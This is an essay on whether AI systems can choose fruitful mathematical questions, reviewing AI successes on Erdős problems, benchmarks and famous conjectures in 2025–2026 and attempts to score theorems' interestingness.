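Mathematics also requires new kinds of ideas more often than chess does. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) argues that a single mathematical problem can demand a concept that someone has to create for it. Its example is a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Thirty-one dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares, because each domino covers one black square and one white square, and the board now has 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. However, the need for new concepts makes problems harder to solve at least as much as it makes questions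 harder to choose, and it has not stopped AI from solving famous problems.

Another difference between chess and mathematics favours machines. Leykekhman quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who observed that one lapse in attention can lose a chess game, while a mathematician can make a reputation with one success among many discarded attempts. Mathematics therefore suits a system that poses many questions, provided someone or something picks out the good ones.

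A network can learn from examples as well as from results, so the missing *z* doesn't settle the matter. AlphaGo, for instance, began by imitating records of human games. Anyone who expects a lasting gap therefore has to explain why taste would also be hard to learn from examples, or why learning it would not be enough. People often treat three such explanations as one, although they lead to different forecasts.

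- (a) *Missing data.* Papers leave out the questions that mathematicians abandoned and their reasons for dropping them. The gap should last until such records exist.
- (b) *Slow feedback.* The worth of a question shows only after years, and then unclearly. The gap should shrink, but slowly.
- (c) *Conferred value.* A question matters because mathematicians decide that it matters. No improvement in AI could close the gap.

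### The questions that mathematicians dropped

Research produces much more than published theorems. *Recursive Reasoning Exploration* (2026) lists tests of plausible routes, failures that reveal a necessary assumption, and decisions about what to pursue next. It notes that much of this stays in notebooks, conversations and memory. Anyone who tries to learn taste from finished papers therefore sees the questions that worked out and hardly any that researchers considered and rejected.

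Papers carry some traces of how their authors worked. In his 2026 essay, Tao describes the "natural friction" in human writing, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which shows readers where the author struggled. He regards it as one of the main ways a field passes on its tacit knowledge. AI can remove this friction, and readers may then learn less about judgement from new papers than from old ones.

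Some evidence suggests that the published record is poor training material. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) relays reports from practitioners that training on the literature and on forums such as MathOverflow gave disappointing results, and that AI companies had to commission new material from mathematicians. His account supports the view that the necessary data is missing, but it weakens the forecast that question choice will stay human, because if companies can pay mathematicians to explain proofs, they can also pay them to explain why they gave up on a question.

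The sociologist Harry Collins, as summarised by Chuma and colleagues, distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. *Relational* tacit knowledge is unstated but can become explicit. The missing-data claim is about this more tractable kind, and a mathematician's reasons for dropping a question seem to belong largely to it. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and Collins does not expect anyone to make it explicit in the foreseeable future.

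Researchers have already begun to fill the gap. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (2024) called for "motivated proofs", which show how someone could have arrived at each step, because ordinary proofs hide the process of discovery. The research system in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) permanently records dead ends in each project's history. Freedman (2026), in *Mathematicians*, proposes a workspace where mathematicians would let AI companies train on everything they type. The AI systems would pass useful ideas to other users and report how much people had used each one, so the workspace would record both choices and outcomes. Mathematicians would have to accept being scooped, though some now refuse even to discuss unfinished work.

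Good records may still not be enough. *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (Li, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had a full account of its own failures but missed the question it contained. The Grothendieck constant, *K*, measures how far an easy continuous version of an optimisation problem can overshoot the hard original. Nobody knows its exact value. The team ran AI models for about five weeks in the summer of 2026, over roughly 240 sessions. The 2,091 calls to a reasoning model cost about $5,400. The system wrote a report on each session and read these reports in later sessions.

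At first the system looked for better constructions, which would lower the known upper bound on *K*. It kept finding that whatever suppressed the unwanted terms in the formula also weakened the main one. It recorded this pattern and went on looking for more constructions. The mathematicians saw that the failures might have a common cause, and that proving this would be valuable, because an earlier theorem would turn a limit on how well constructions of this type could do into a lower bound on *K*. They redirected the system to look for such a proof, and it found one, showing that *K* is at least 6π/11, or about 1.7135. The previous lower bound was about 1.6769.

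Li and colleagues conclude that the system was strong at technical execution but much less reliable at research judgement. This is only one project, and the system read a few hundred reports rather than training on thousands. But it had the kind of record described as missing in claim (a), and people still had to find the good question in it. That makes it less likely that collecting such records alone will close the gap.

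### Verdicts that take decades

An example from history supports the slow-feedback claim. In 1936 Paul Erdős and Paul Turán asked how large a set of whole numbers can be without containing long evenly spaced runs, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Tao credits them with good taste for pursuing the question. They conjectured that any set making up a positive share of the whole numbers must contain such runs of every length. In 1946 a construction by Felix Behrend ruled out the most ambitious of their other conjectures. Klaus Roth proved the positive-share conjecture for runs of three numbers in 1953, and Endre Szemerédi proved it in full in 1975, 39 years after Erdős and Turán published their paper.

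Much of the value lay in things the question did not mention. Szemerédi's proof introduced a lemma about very large networks that turned out to have a huge number of unexpected uses. Hillel Furstenberg found a second proof through ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods, and opened another line of research. Tao and Ben Green later built on several of these approaches to show that the prime numbers contain evenly spaced runs of every length. A training program that needed a value of *z* for the 1936 question would have had little evidence for one in 1950, and Behrend's result might even have looked like a bad sign.

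The feedback is also noisy, as Thurston's early career illustrates. He proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out". Thurston believed plenty of approachable and interesting questions remained. He thought people left because of papers that were hard for newcomers to read and the lack of credit left for anyone else. A system that judged questions by how many people followed them up would have rated foliations a poor choice.

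A system that relied on expert opinion would have misjudged Thurston's next subject, his geometrization conjecture about the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces. The conjecture went against thirty years of trends in topology, and topologists took a while to understand what it meant and what it was good for. Grigori Perelman eventually proved it, and with it the Poincaré conjecture, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

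Yet doctoral students acquire taste in much less than the 39 years it can take to find out whether a question was good. They propose questions, an adviser winces or looks interested, and after some years they can judge for themselves. *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste* describes the same process, in which a student makes a real choice, gets it wrong in front of someone better, and feels the correction. If such reactions are enough for students, they might be enough for a machine, and *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) already tries to learn interestingness from mathematicians' own selections. A machine trained this way would pick up the experts' mistakes along with their taste, as students do.

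Collas objects that a trained ranking system can only optimise an existing proxy, while nobody knows until later whether mathematicians can build on a concept. He is right about the timing, but human mathematicians face the same delay whenever they choose a question. The delay explains why choosing is hard for everyone and gives no special reason to expect machines to be worse at it.

We already know how fruitful many old questions turned out to be, but that record is awkward to use. Developers would have to keep later texts out of a system's training data, since a model trained on texts about Szemerédi's theorem would recall what came of the 1936 question rather than predict it. The record may also be partly out of date, because some questions were valuable because people had to invent techniques to answer them, and an AI system may now answer similar questions without anyone learning a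 technique.

Making proofs easier to produce only partly shortens the wait for new verdicts on which questions are fruitful, because those verdicts also depend on acceptance by other mathematicians. Tao calls that acceptance "slow and human", and better tools cannot speed it up much. Slow acceptance mainly delays confirmation that an AI system has taste, which the system might have acquired years earlier.

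### Who decides what matters

The last claim would hold however good AI became. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, points out that all true theorems are equally true and that most have no direct practical use. Their significance comes from the value people assign to them. Mathematicians can use AI to explore and evaluate questions, he writes, "but a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". He calls this point categorical because people are the standard for what matters, not competitors that a machine could overtake.

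Others also locate the value of mathematics in people. Thurston half-seriously defined mathematics as what mathematicians study, and mathematicians as the humans who advance human understanding of it. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the Fields medallist Maryna Viazovska finds mathematical value in posing meaningful questions and understanding the answers. If the goal is human understanding, people are the final judges of whether a question served it.

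But mathematicians could have the final say over which questions matter to them without being the best at proposing those questions. Only you can decide which novels you enjoy, yet a good bookseller may predict your choice better than you can. Similarly, an AI system could propose a question that no mathematician had thought of, and mathematicians could then decide that it matters to them. That would put the system on the fourth step of the ladder from solving to originating, and a connected series of such questions could put it on the fifth. Braverman does not rule this out. He says that the task for mathematicians is not to stay ahead of AI, "even when it comes to proposing good questions". His claim about who has authority still holds, but it is not a forecast of how well AI will choose questions.

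Mathematicians have the authority to call a question important, but that doesn't make it fruitful. Szemerédi's lemma became valuable because mathematicians kept finding that they could prove things with it. In another comment on Woit's post, the mathematician Peter Shor wrote that almost the only sure sign of a worthwhile research direction is that it connects with other areas of mathematics. Whether such connections exist doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A machine could find them, and the community's opinion would affect only how soon people noticed.

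Braverman's argument does raise one practical difficulty for developers. He compares easily produced proofs to gold made by alchemy. If someone learned to make gold, its price would collapse within hours, and nobody would accuse the appraisers of cheating. Mathematicians should likewise change what they reward as proofs become easy to produce. If they do, the preferences of a system trained on judgements from 2020 will be out of date. It could catch up by learning from newer judgements, so the mismatch would be temporary.

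In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) show how easily the authority to choose questions can be confused with the ability to choose them well. They want the profession to care less about priority and publication records and more about understanding, judgement and vision. They write that mathematicians will still be needed to formulate and prioritise questions even if AI becomes so strong that human help with research makes little difference. They then concede that AI may eventually do this better too, and fall back on the argument that mathematics exists to expand human understanding. That is a good reason to keep employing mathematicians, but it is not evidence that they will continue to choose better questions than machines.

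*Research profiles and the mathematical landscape* (2026) gives a more practical reason for keeping people in charge. Computing power, energy and the time needed to understand an argument are all limited, so somebody has to decide how to use them, and people must be able to explain and contest those decisions. Collas considers choosing definitions the deepest form of taste. He accepts that machines may come to do it, but adds that someone must still recognise a good choice.

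Mathematicians could still determine which forecast comes true, because an AI-originated research programme needs them to take it up for its content. They might decline on principle, for lack of time, or because too few people are left doing research. There would then be no such programme by the end of 2036, and the forecast of a lasting gap would be correct even if AI systems had been posing excellent questions for years.

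## What the problems AI has solved show about choosing questions

If Poincaré was right that mathematicians create by choosing, optimists can argue that AI systems must already choose well, because they now write long proofs and a long proof takes thousands of choices. Whether this argument works depends on what the systems chose, what people had chosen for them, and how much people steered them, which is often hard to find out. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) points out that several famous results of mid-2026 were released without their prompts, so human insight may have guided the search more than outsiders can tell.

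### The Erdős problems

Erdős posed thousands of questions besides the 1936 one about evenly spaced runs. Some were central to their fields, and others were little more than passing remarks. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how he had to work out the most sensible version of a problem when its wording was unclear. So before an AI system read one of these problems, Erdős had judged it worth asking and Bloom had settled its exact meaning.

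AI's first successes with the list came from searching the literature. One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, singled out problem #339 because he thought it looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used it to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. ChatGPT had to recognise solutions, sometimes in papers that never mentioned Erdős, but it didn't have to produce any mathematics.

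That December two amateurs in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, started giving batches of Erdős problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It made little progress when they described a problem as unsolved, so they learned to present the problems as easier than they were. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for #333, but a few hours later another user found that Erdős had settled the question in 1977. On 4 January 2026 they obtained a proof for #728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier one. Tao judged that the AI had solved it "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. The model found the proof, but no person or AI had picked out #728 as a particularly good question.

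Tao also gave several reasons for caution about such results. Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and many of the easier ones have had no serious attention, so a problem may have stayed open for fifty years because nobody tried it. The literature may contain a solution that the website's users have missed. People seldom report failures, so published successes are a poor guide to the success rate. Tao noticed that solutions tended to be simpler when AI had done more of the work, partly because people can run AI systems unattended on hundreds of obscure problems, which often have simple solutions. On harder problems, people still planned the strategy and AI supplied calculations or pieces of the proof. He estimated that the tools of January 2026 could solve only 1 to 2% of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help.

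For choosing questions, the neglect of these problems matters more than their difficulty. Sutherland told Scientific American that most Erdős problems stand alone and that their solutions need not have broader implications. Solutions to the obscure ones are rarely worth submitting to a journal. Some of the neglect was accidental, because Erdős's problems were scattered across more than 1,000 papers until Bloom began collecting them. But an expert who came across one and left it alone may have judged that it would lead nowhere, and an AI system that works through the whole list doesn't make that judgement.

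In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported that its best system had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) on its own. The team chose those 353 because someone had already written them in formal logic, so the choice in effect depended on what the verifier could check.

The result that OpenAI announced on 20 May was much more significant. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. Most mathematicians believed him. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows, using algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation.

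Erdős posed this problem and OpenAI selected it, but solving it involved two unusual choices, which were to look for a counterexample to something most experts believed and to use tools from a distant field to find it. The model seems to have chosen the tools itself. It may also have chosen to look for a counterexample, but it is hard to be sure without seeing the prompt.

Bloom and three other mathematicians soon used techniques related to those in the disproof to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, which says roughly that a set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. So a model working on a posed problem produced a fruitful idea, and people decided where else to try it.

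### Problems set as tests

The cleanest measurements of AI's ability to solve problems come from tests in which organisers choose the problems in advance and nobody helps the system. One such test is FrontierMath, run by the research institute Epoch AI, whose problems have answers that the problem writers know and a program can check. When Epoch launched the hardest set, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). But the problem writers had already decided what to ask and what form the answer should take, so the systems only had to choose a method.

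Epoch AI also maintains a set of 50 problems that were unsolved when mathematicians contributed them. *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch sorts them by significance, using mathematicians' opinions, because some results in mathematics matter more than others. After OpenAI's announcements of August 2026, Understanding AI noted that AI had solved three of the 50, mostly among the less interesting ones.

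In September Epoch AI changed its rules on credit. It had counted a problem as solved by AI only if the system worked alone, and credited people with everything else. Then people solved several problems by directing an AI system through many rounds, and would probably have failed without it, so Epoch introduced the label "human + AI". The label doesn't distinguish people who corrected a calculation from people who supplied the main idea, which is the distinction that matters for question selection.

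First Proof's second batch, in June 2026, tested AI systems without steering. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, collected ten problems that had come up in mathematicians' research. The contributors had an unpublished proof of each problem, at most eight pages long. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, allowed no interaction after the start, and had expert referees grade the anonymised solutions.

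For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave a solution that passed. One solution, to a problem about equations with random terms, took a different approach from the human proof and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on one problem in metric geometry. The systems tended to do best when a problem resembled published work, even though the organisers had tried to exclude problems with a similar proof in the literature. Three systems solved one problem by translating its author's proof of an earlier, analogous result, and several solutions copied his terminology without citing him.

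The referees also noticed that the systems often wrote out the routine parts of an argument in detail and passed quickly over the hardest steps. This fault is close to a failure of taste, because recognising which step is difficult is much like recognising which question matters. A less interesting explanation is that a system can identify the hard step but can't prove it, so it covers the gap with a phrase like "standard arguments", as students do.

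Like the first batch, this one tested only proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues have not yet proposed a concrete way to test whether AI can find good conjectures, definitions or frameworks. Their problems came from people's research, so a person had already judged each one worth pursuing.

AI helped select one set of problems. Researchers took 2,649 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and asked Google's Gemini to pick 500 that were non-trivial, interesting, not famous and suitable for automated proof. Adamczewski used 492 of them to compare language models. Without human guidance, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30%) with a limit of $50 per attempt, and Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of a random subset of 100 with a limit of $200.

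Gemini was choosing among conjectures that people had proposed, though, and using criteria that people had written. One prolific contributor, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of the conjectures. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no outside links or references, and Adamczewski thinks that most had received little attention. The solve rates show that Gemini picked many problems that AI could solve, but not whether those problems were interesting.

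### Hundreds of results from single prompts

When OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, Willison (2026) remarked at the time that the company hadn't said how many problems it had attempted without success. In its October release, OpenAI gave a figure, reporting results on 372 of about 4,000 problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI presents 63% of the 372 as fully solved, with special cases solved in another 27%. OpenAI supplied the problems, and for most results its only other guidance was a single prompt to a single agent. Only ten of the proofs come with their prompts, and the partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis did not come from the standard procedure.

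With so little help, the model must have made most of the decisions inside its proofs, and some were very good. For example, mathematicians had got stuck on the fractions version of Hilbert's tenth problem because nobody could define the whole numbers inside the fractions by a formula of the required kind. The model's proof doesn't need such a definition.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports that his favourite trick appears in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a smooth space with a layered object from ergodic theory. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun that Hannah Alpert later extended, and both papers also appear in the solutions, which he calls deeply creative. Poincaré prized distant combinations like these, which the AI found by starting from a human idea.

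The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture goes further, because its central object seems to be new. The conjecture, posed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot, implies that for many optimisation problems, no feasible method can get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard one does. Researchers had worked out many of these consequences before anyone knew whether the conjecture was true, so it was already known to be fruitful, and Khot deserves the credit for that.

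Proofs in this area often depend on a suitable code, a way of writing down a choice with enough redundancy that checking a few positions can reveal an error. The classic example, the *long code*, records one of *n* options by listing the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the options. This takes 2ⁿ positions, which is eight for three options and about a billion for thirty. A researcher has to find a code that is easy to test and still fits the rest of the proof.

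Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the reactions she sent to her husband, Scott Aaronson, on the night of the release. She found that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which is built by a strange recursive construction and is neither the long code nor its relative, the short code. This is strong evidence that an AI system can invent a concept it needs, not only select from known ones.

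Moshkovitz also thought there might still be a proof using a different code, one she considers natural. If she is right, the system found an object that works but missed the one an expert would have preferred. Such first impressions are unreliable, since new constructions often look bizarre until people get used to them. But naturalness is part of what mathematicians mean by taste, and the task didn't require it.

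### How people steered the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that the zeros of Riemann's function (the points where it equals zero) all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. In August 2026, staff at Anthropic asked Claude to try to prove it. Claude failed, but found a way to show that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, a higher share than anyone had proved before. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and delegated the vetting to 60 other copies of itself.

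Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product. Claude volunteered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. None of these cases comes closer to an AI system choosing its own question, because Claude recognised a finding that nobody had requested. However, mathematicians had been raising that percentage for decades, so Claude only had to notice that it had made progress on a well-known question.

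More is known about the steering behind the full proof in November, because Alpöge has described it. He had planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and he supplied the analogy that the proof started from.

Mathematicians have long known how to prove a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One method, due to Sergei Stepanov, works by counting. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, so if it vanishes at *N* points, then *N* ≤ *d*. If it vanishes *m* times over at each point, as (*x* − 2)³ does three times over at *x* = 2, then *mN* ≤ *d*, so *N* ≤ *d*/*m*. A polynomial of degree 600 can therefore vanish three times over at no more than 200 points. The bound improves as *m* grows, provided that *d* grows more slowly.

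Whole numbers have no obvious notion of multiplicity. Multiplicity depends on derivatives, and Alpöge compares finding it over the integers to differentiating whole numbers. He had noticed that an argument published by OpenAI was essentially Stepanov's method without multiplicity. He says he pointed Claude toward combining two very different ideas in a simplified setting, then guided it to the corresponding situation for the primes.

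From there, Claude increasingly took over. To imitate multiplicity, the proof uses a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, or a thousand lifts when *X* is a million. Alpöge says this is the suggestion that will astonish other mathematicians. He adds that he doesn't know the theory behind the later steps well, so he is very unlikely to have dictated them.

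In this account, a person chose the problem, the analogy and the setting, and the system chose most of the constructions. The account comes from one participant, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that made the system. If anything, that might tempt him to understate his own part. He warns that his timeline came from Claude and that he is partly paraphrasing a summary he doesn't fully follow, which he expects to correct. The early guidance still looks important, because finding the right analogy can take most of the work.

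OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, also relied on earlier human work. According to Scientific American, the model used an approach called forcing, which the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed.

### What a fixed target tells the system

AI systems have reached the second step of the ladder from solving to originating, where a system picks sub-questions inside a given problem. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked 1,484,729 definitions, lemmas and other declarations on which the theorems in Alpöge's release depend. Most of them must be routine, but a proof that large contains many intermediate statements that no person had thought to ask about, and a person or an AI system had to decide that they were worth proving.

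Picking lemmas looks like real progress towards choosing questions, given Polanyi's description of how investigators choose problems. A system that picks lemmas constantly estimates which ones it can prove. It also estimates whether a proof would be worth the effort, but only by how much the lemma would help it reach the target.

That special form is much easier. Let *p* be the system's chance of proving a target theorem with the effort available, and *p*(*L*) its chance once it has lemma *L*. For the purposes of this search, the value of the lemma is

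*V*(*L*) = *p*(*L*) − *p*.

Suppose that *p* is 5%, that lemma A would raise it to 30% and that lemma B would raise it to 6%. Suppose also that B would raise the chance of solving each of 100 problems in other fields by 10 percentage points. B would then lead to about ten additional theorems, but a search directed at the one target would still choose A over B, because A adds 25 points to *p* and B adds only one.

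To measure B's full value, we would have to add up its effects on many targets, *w*₁*V*₁(*B*) + *w*₂*V*₂(*B*) + …, where each weight *w* is how much that target matters. Somebody has to choose the weights, which again means deciding which questions matter. The sum also leaves out problems nobody has stated yet. A new research programme consists largely of such problems, so a system can't use existing targets to determine which of its ideas will help.

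Bessis's second-best theorem shows that much of a mathematician's work can lie outside proving a stated result. He says the theorem is easy to prove after some preliminaries, and that even these only require rewriting a dozen or so classical papers with slightly more general axioms. He offers this as a counterexample to the idea that proving theorems is the hard part of a mathematician's job. An AI system given the theorem might have proved it quickly, and someone who read only the proof would never guess what had been difficult.

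Targets can even cause good work to be overlooked. Adamczewski's benchmark gives a system credit only for proving a conjecture or its negation. A system that instead showed that the conjecture would imply a solution to a famous open problem would score zero, though mathematicians would often accept that as the final result on the conjecture for now. In the Grothendieck project, too, the system kept to its original target until people changed it.

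Targets don't reward short proofs either. Alpöge released a Lean proof of 17 million lines, and within five days there was a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the length, so much of the original was evidently unnecessary. But Alpöge says he released the proof in a hurry, before looking for shorter arguments, so its length is only weak evidence that the system can't tell what is essential.

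Optimists can reasonably reply that human mathematicians also develop much of their taste by working on problems that other people posed, and that some of the most fruitful ideas began as tools for a single problem. Szemerédi developed his lemma to prove the Erdős–Turán conjecture, and the number-theoretic method in the unit distance disproof was used elsewhere within weeks. A system that solves enough hard problems will produce many such tools, and some will be fruitful even if it built them only to solve the problem at hand.

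That would make AI a rich source of material for research programmes. To originate a programme, the system would also have to notice that a tool was useful beyond its first application and build new questions around it. Bloom and his colleagues did this with the unit distance result. Sauer did it with his own trick over several papers, before the model extended the trick to two more problems that people had chosen. Solving hard problems therefore uses much of the skill needed to choose questions, but not the part needed to set the direction of research.

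### Whether AI wins mainly by counterexample

Someone could doubt even the claim about lemmas. A single example can refute a conjecture that would take a whole theory to prove. In July 2026, for instance, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain kind of polynomial formula can always be undone by another polynomial formula. Anyone can check the counterexample by algebra. If most of AI's successes were like this, they would show much more skill at searching than at building arguments.

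djbinder's count of December 2026 makes it possible to test this suspicion. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned, 32 fell in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results that people had obtained over the past decade. AI systems were, if anything, slightly less dependent on counterexamples than people were.

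The proportion is almost the same in OpenAI's October release, where Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results (21%), though many results probably appear in both counts. The remaining results include general proofs, such as the one for the Unique Games Conjecture, where the system had to choose a strategy as well as find an object. Counterexamples don't always come from simple search either. The unit distance disproof, for example, needed a sophisticated construction from another field.

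So the evidence for skill inside problems holds up under this test. The count can't extend the argument further, because it ranks problems by how many papers they appear in, which favors questions that many mathematicians have already chosen to discuss. A question first posed by an AI system in 2026 would be nowhere near the top 300, however good it was.

### Why laboratories choose famous problems

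AI companies have strong reasons to work on problems of this kind. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* explains that mathematicians have long prized solving open problems partly because it is the easiest way to verify that someone has done something new and interesting. A solution to an open problem is new, and if experts have cared about the problem for years, they will probably find the solution interesting. Solving one therefore lets a company impress people who cannot judge the work itself.

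Experts would have to spend time on a new question before they could say whether it was any good, and a company would have little to announce in the meantime. Outside evaluators face the same difficulty. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in mathematics by counting solved problems on five existing lists, and calls this measure crude. By mid-August 2026, METR had found three problems on those lists that AI had helped to solve, including the Jacobian conjecture.

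This selection weakens the evidence for both forecasts. A system that people give only stated problems will build up a record of solving them whether or not it could have chosen good questions itself, so optimists can't treat a long record as evidence of taste. The shortage of famous AI-posed questions is also weak evidence for pessimism, since companies have had less reason to look for such questions and journalists less reason to report them.

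Earlier in 2026, people worried about a different selection effect, that companies might have been announcing the famous problems that happened to suit AI and keeping quiet about the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis answered this worry. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his argument that no other mathematical problem had been named in advance so often as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Nobody could have picked it afterwards because it turned out to be easy. Yudkowsky's argument is persuasive about difficulty, and his conclusion concerns things that "you can definitely test". Because the problem was named in advance, the proof is better evidence of how well AI solves problems, but people still chose the problem.

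The people who choose targets for AI are developing their own taste in problems. Alpöge praises staff at OpenAI for selecting the Ehrhart conjecture, which they had earlier success with. While working on a further case of the conjecture, he saw the AI-assisted argument handle a difficult type of equation accurately, and immediately concluded that Navier–Stokes would be solved. The conjecture was a good choice partly because its solution showed what AI could do, a reason Erdős and Hilbert never had for posing a problem.

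## Whether the worth of a mathematical question can be scored

The optimistic forecast depends on a practical way to check fruitfulness, such as a score that a program could compute in advance. If good questions usually scored higher than bad ones, developers could train a question-posing system on the score, much as they train provers on the results of Lean's proof checks. Researchers have been trying to build such scores for about fifty years.

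### Simple measures of interest

The first scores were rules of thumb that programmers wrote by hand. *What makes a theorem interesting?*, by Silvère Gangloff, describes how a 1976 program called AM rated a concept partly by how many examples it had and by its links to other highly rated concepts. AM rediscovered the prime numbers this way. *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, by Colton, Bundy and Walsh, compares how five discovery programs estimated interestingness. Many recent systems rely on a single measure, though the system in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) searches for its own. All the usual measures have counterexamples, where the score doesn't match how interesting the mathematics is.

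Novelty is too easy to achieve to be a good measure of worth. A mathematician can slightly widen the setting of a known theorem and adapt the proof, and the result will be new without being worth reading. But restating an old theorem can be valuable if it shortens many other proofs, even though it adds no new fact.

A program can measure a statement's surprise by how low a probability a language model assigns to it, but this measure also gives high scores to uninteresting strings of random digits. Gangloff found that named theorems in Mathlib were less surprising to one language model than other theorems from the same field in about 70% of comparisons. Gangloff hid the theorems' names, but the model's training data probably still included discussions of many of them.

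Another measure divides the length of a theorem's proof by the length of its statement, because a short statement that needs a long proof seems deep. But routine calculations can be long too, and Euclid needed only a few lines to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The measure also depends on who wrote the proof. Alpöge's original Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis scores more than 200 times higher than the shortened version.

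Compression measures how much shorter a library becomes because it states a result once and reuses it. If *u* later proofs use a theorem whose proof has length *p* and whose statement has length *s*, the saving is

(*u* − 1) · *p* − *s*,

with *u* − 1 replaced by zero if nobody uses the theorem. A lemma with a 200-symbol proof, a 20-symbol statement and 50 uses saves 49 × 200 − 20 = 9,780 symbols. A dull lemma about rearranging sums could easily score that well, while a celebrated theorem that nothing else in the library uses would score below zero. Counting later uses directly has the same weakness, and the count arrives too late to help anyone choose.

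A useful score only has to rank the statements it is given, and it can make mistakes. *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (2024) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program that produces theorems, whether it will produce interesting ones. This result doesn't rule out a useful score. The same limit applies to much simpler properties of programs, such as whether a program will ever print the number 7.

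### Learning from what mathematicians single out

Gangloff combined fifteen measures and weighted them using mathematicians' choices. The data come from the 237,115 hand-written theorems in Mathlib. Three groups have singled out some of these theorems. Contributors list the main results at the top of each file (3,205 theorems), curators keep lists of famous theorems and standard undergraduate topics, and the wider community names some results (1,684 theorems), such as Fermat's little theorem.

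All fifteen measures are available as soon as someone has proved a theorem. Some describe the statement, such as its length and its novelty compared with earlier results. Others describe the proof, such as its length relative to the statement, the number of subfields it draws on, and its *dependency height*, the longest chain of earlier results beneath it. The score is a weighted sum,

*I*(*x*) = *w*₁*φ*₁(*x*) + … + *w*₁₅*φ*₁₅(*x*),

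where *φ*ₖ(*x*) is the theorem's percentile on measure *k* within its own subfield. A statistical procedure chose the weights *w* that best separated the selected theorems from the rest, and Gangloff tested them on files that the procedure had not used.

The test statistic is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the probability that the score ranks a theorem that mathematicians singled out above one from the same subfield that they did not. With two selected theorems and three others there are six such pairs, so a score that ranks five of them correctly has an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

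| What the score uses | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Dependency height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Measures of the statement only | 0.674 | 0.800 | 0.793 |
| All fifteen measures | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| A language model's rating of the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
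| All fifteen measures and the language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

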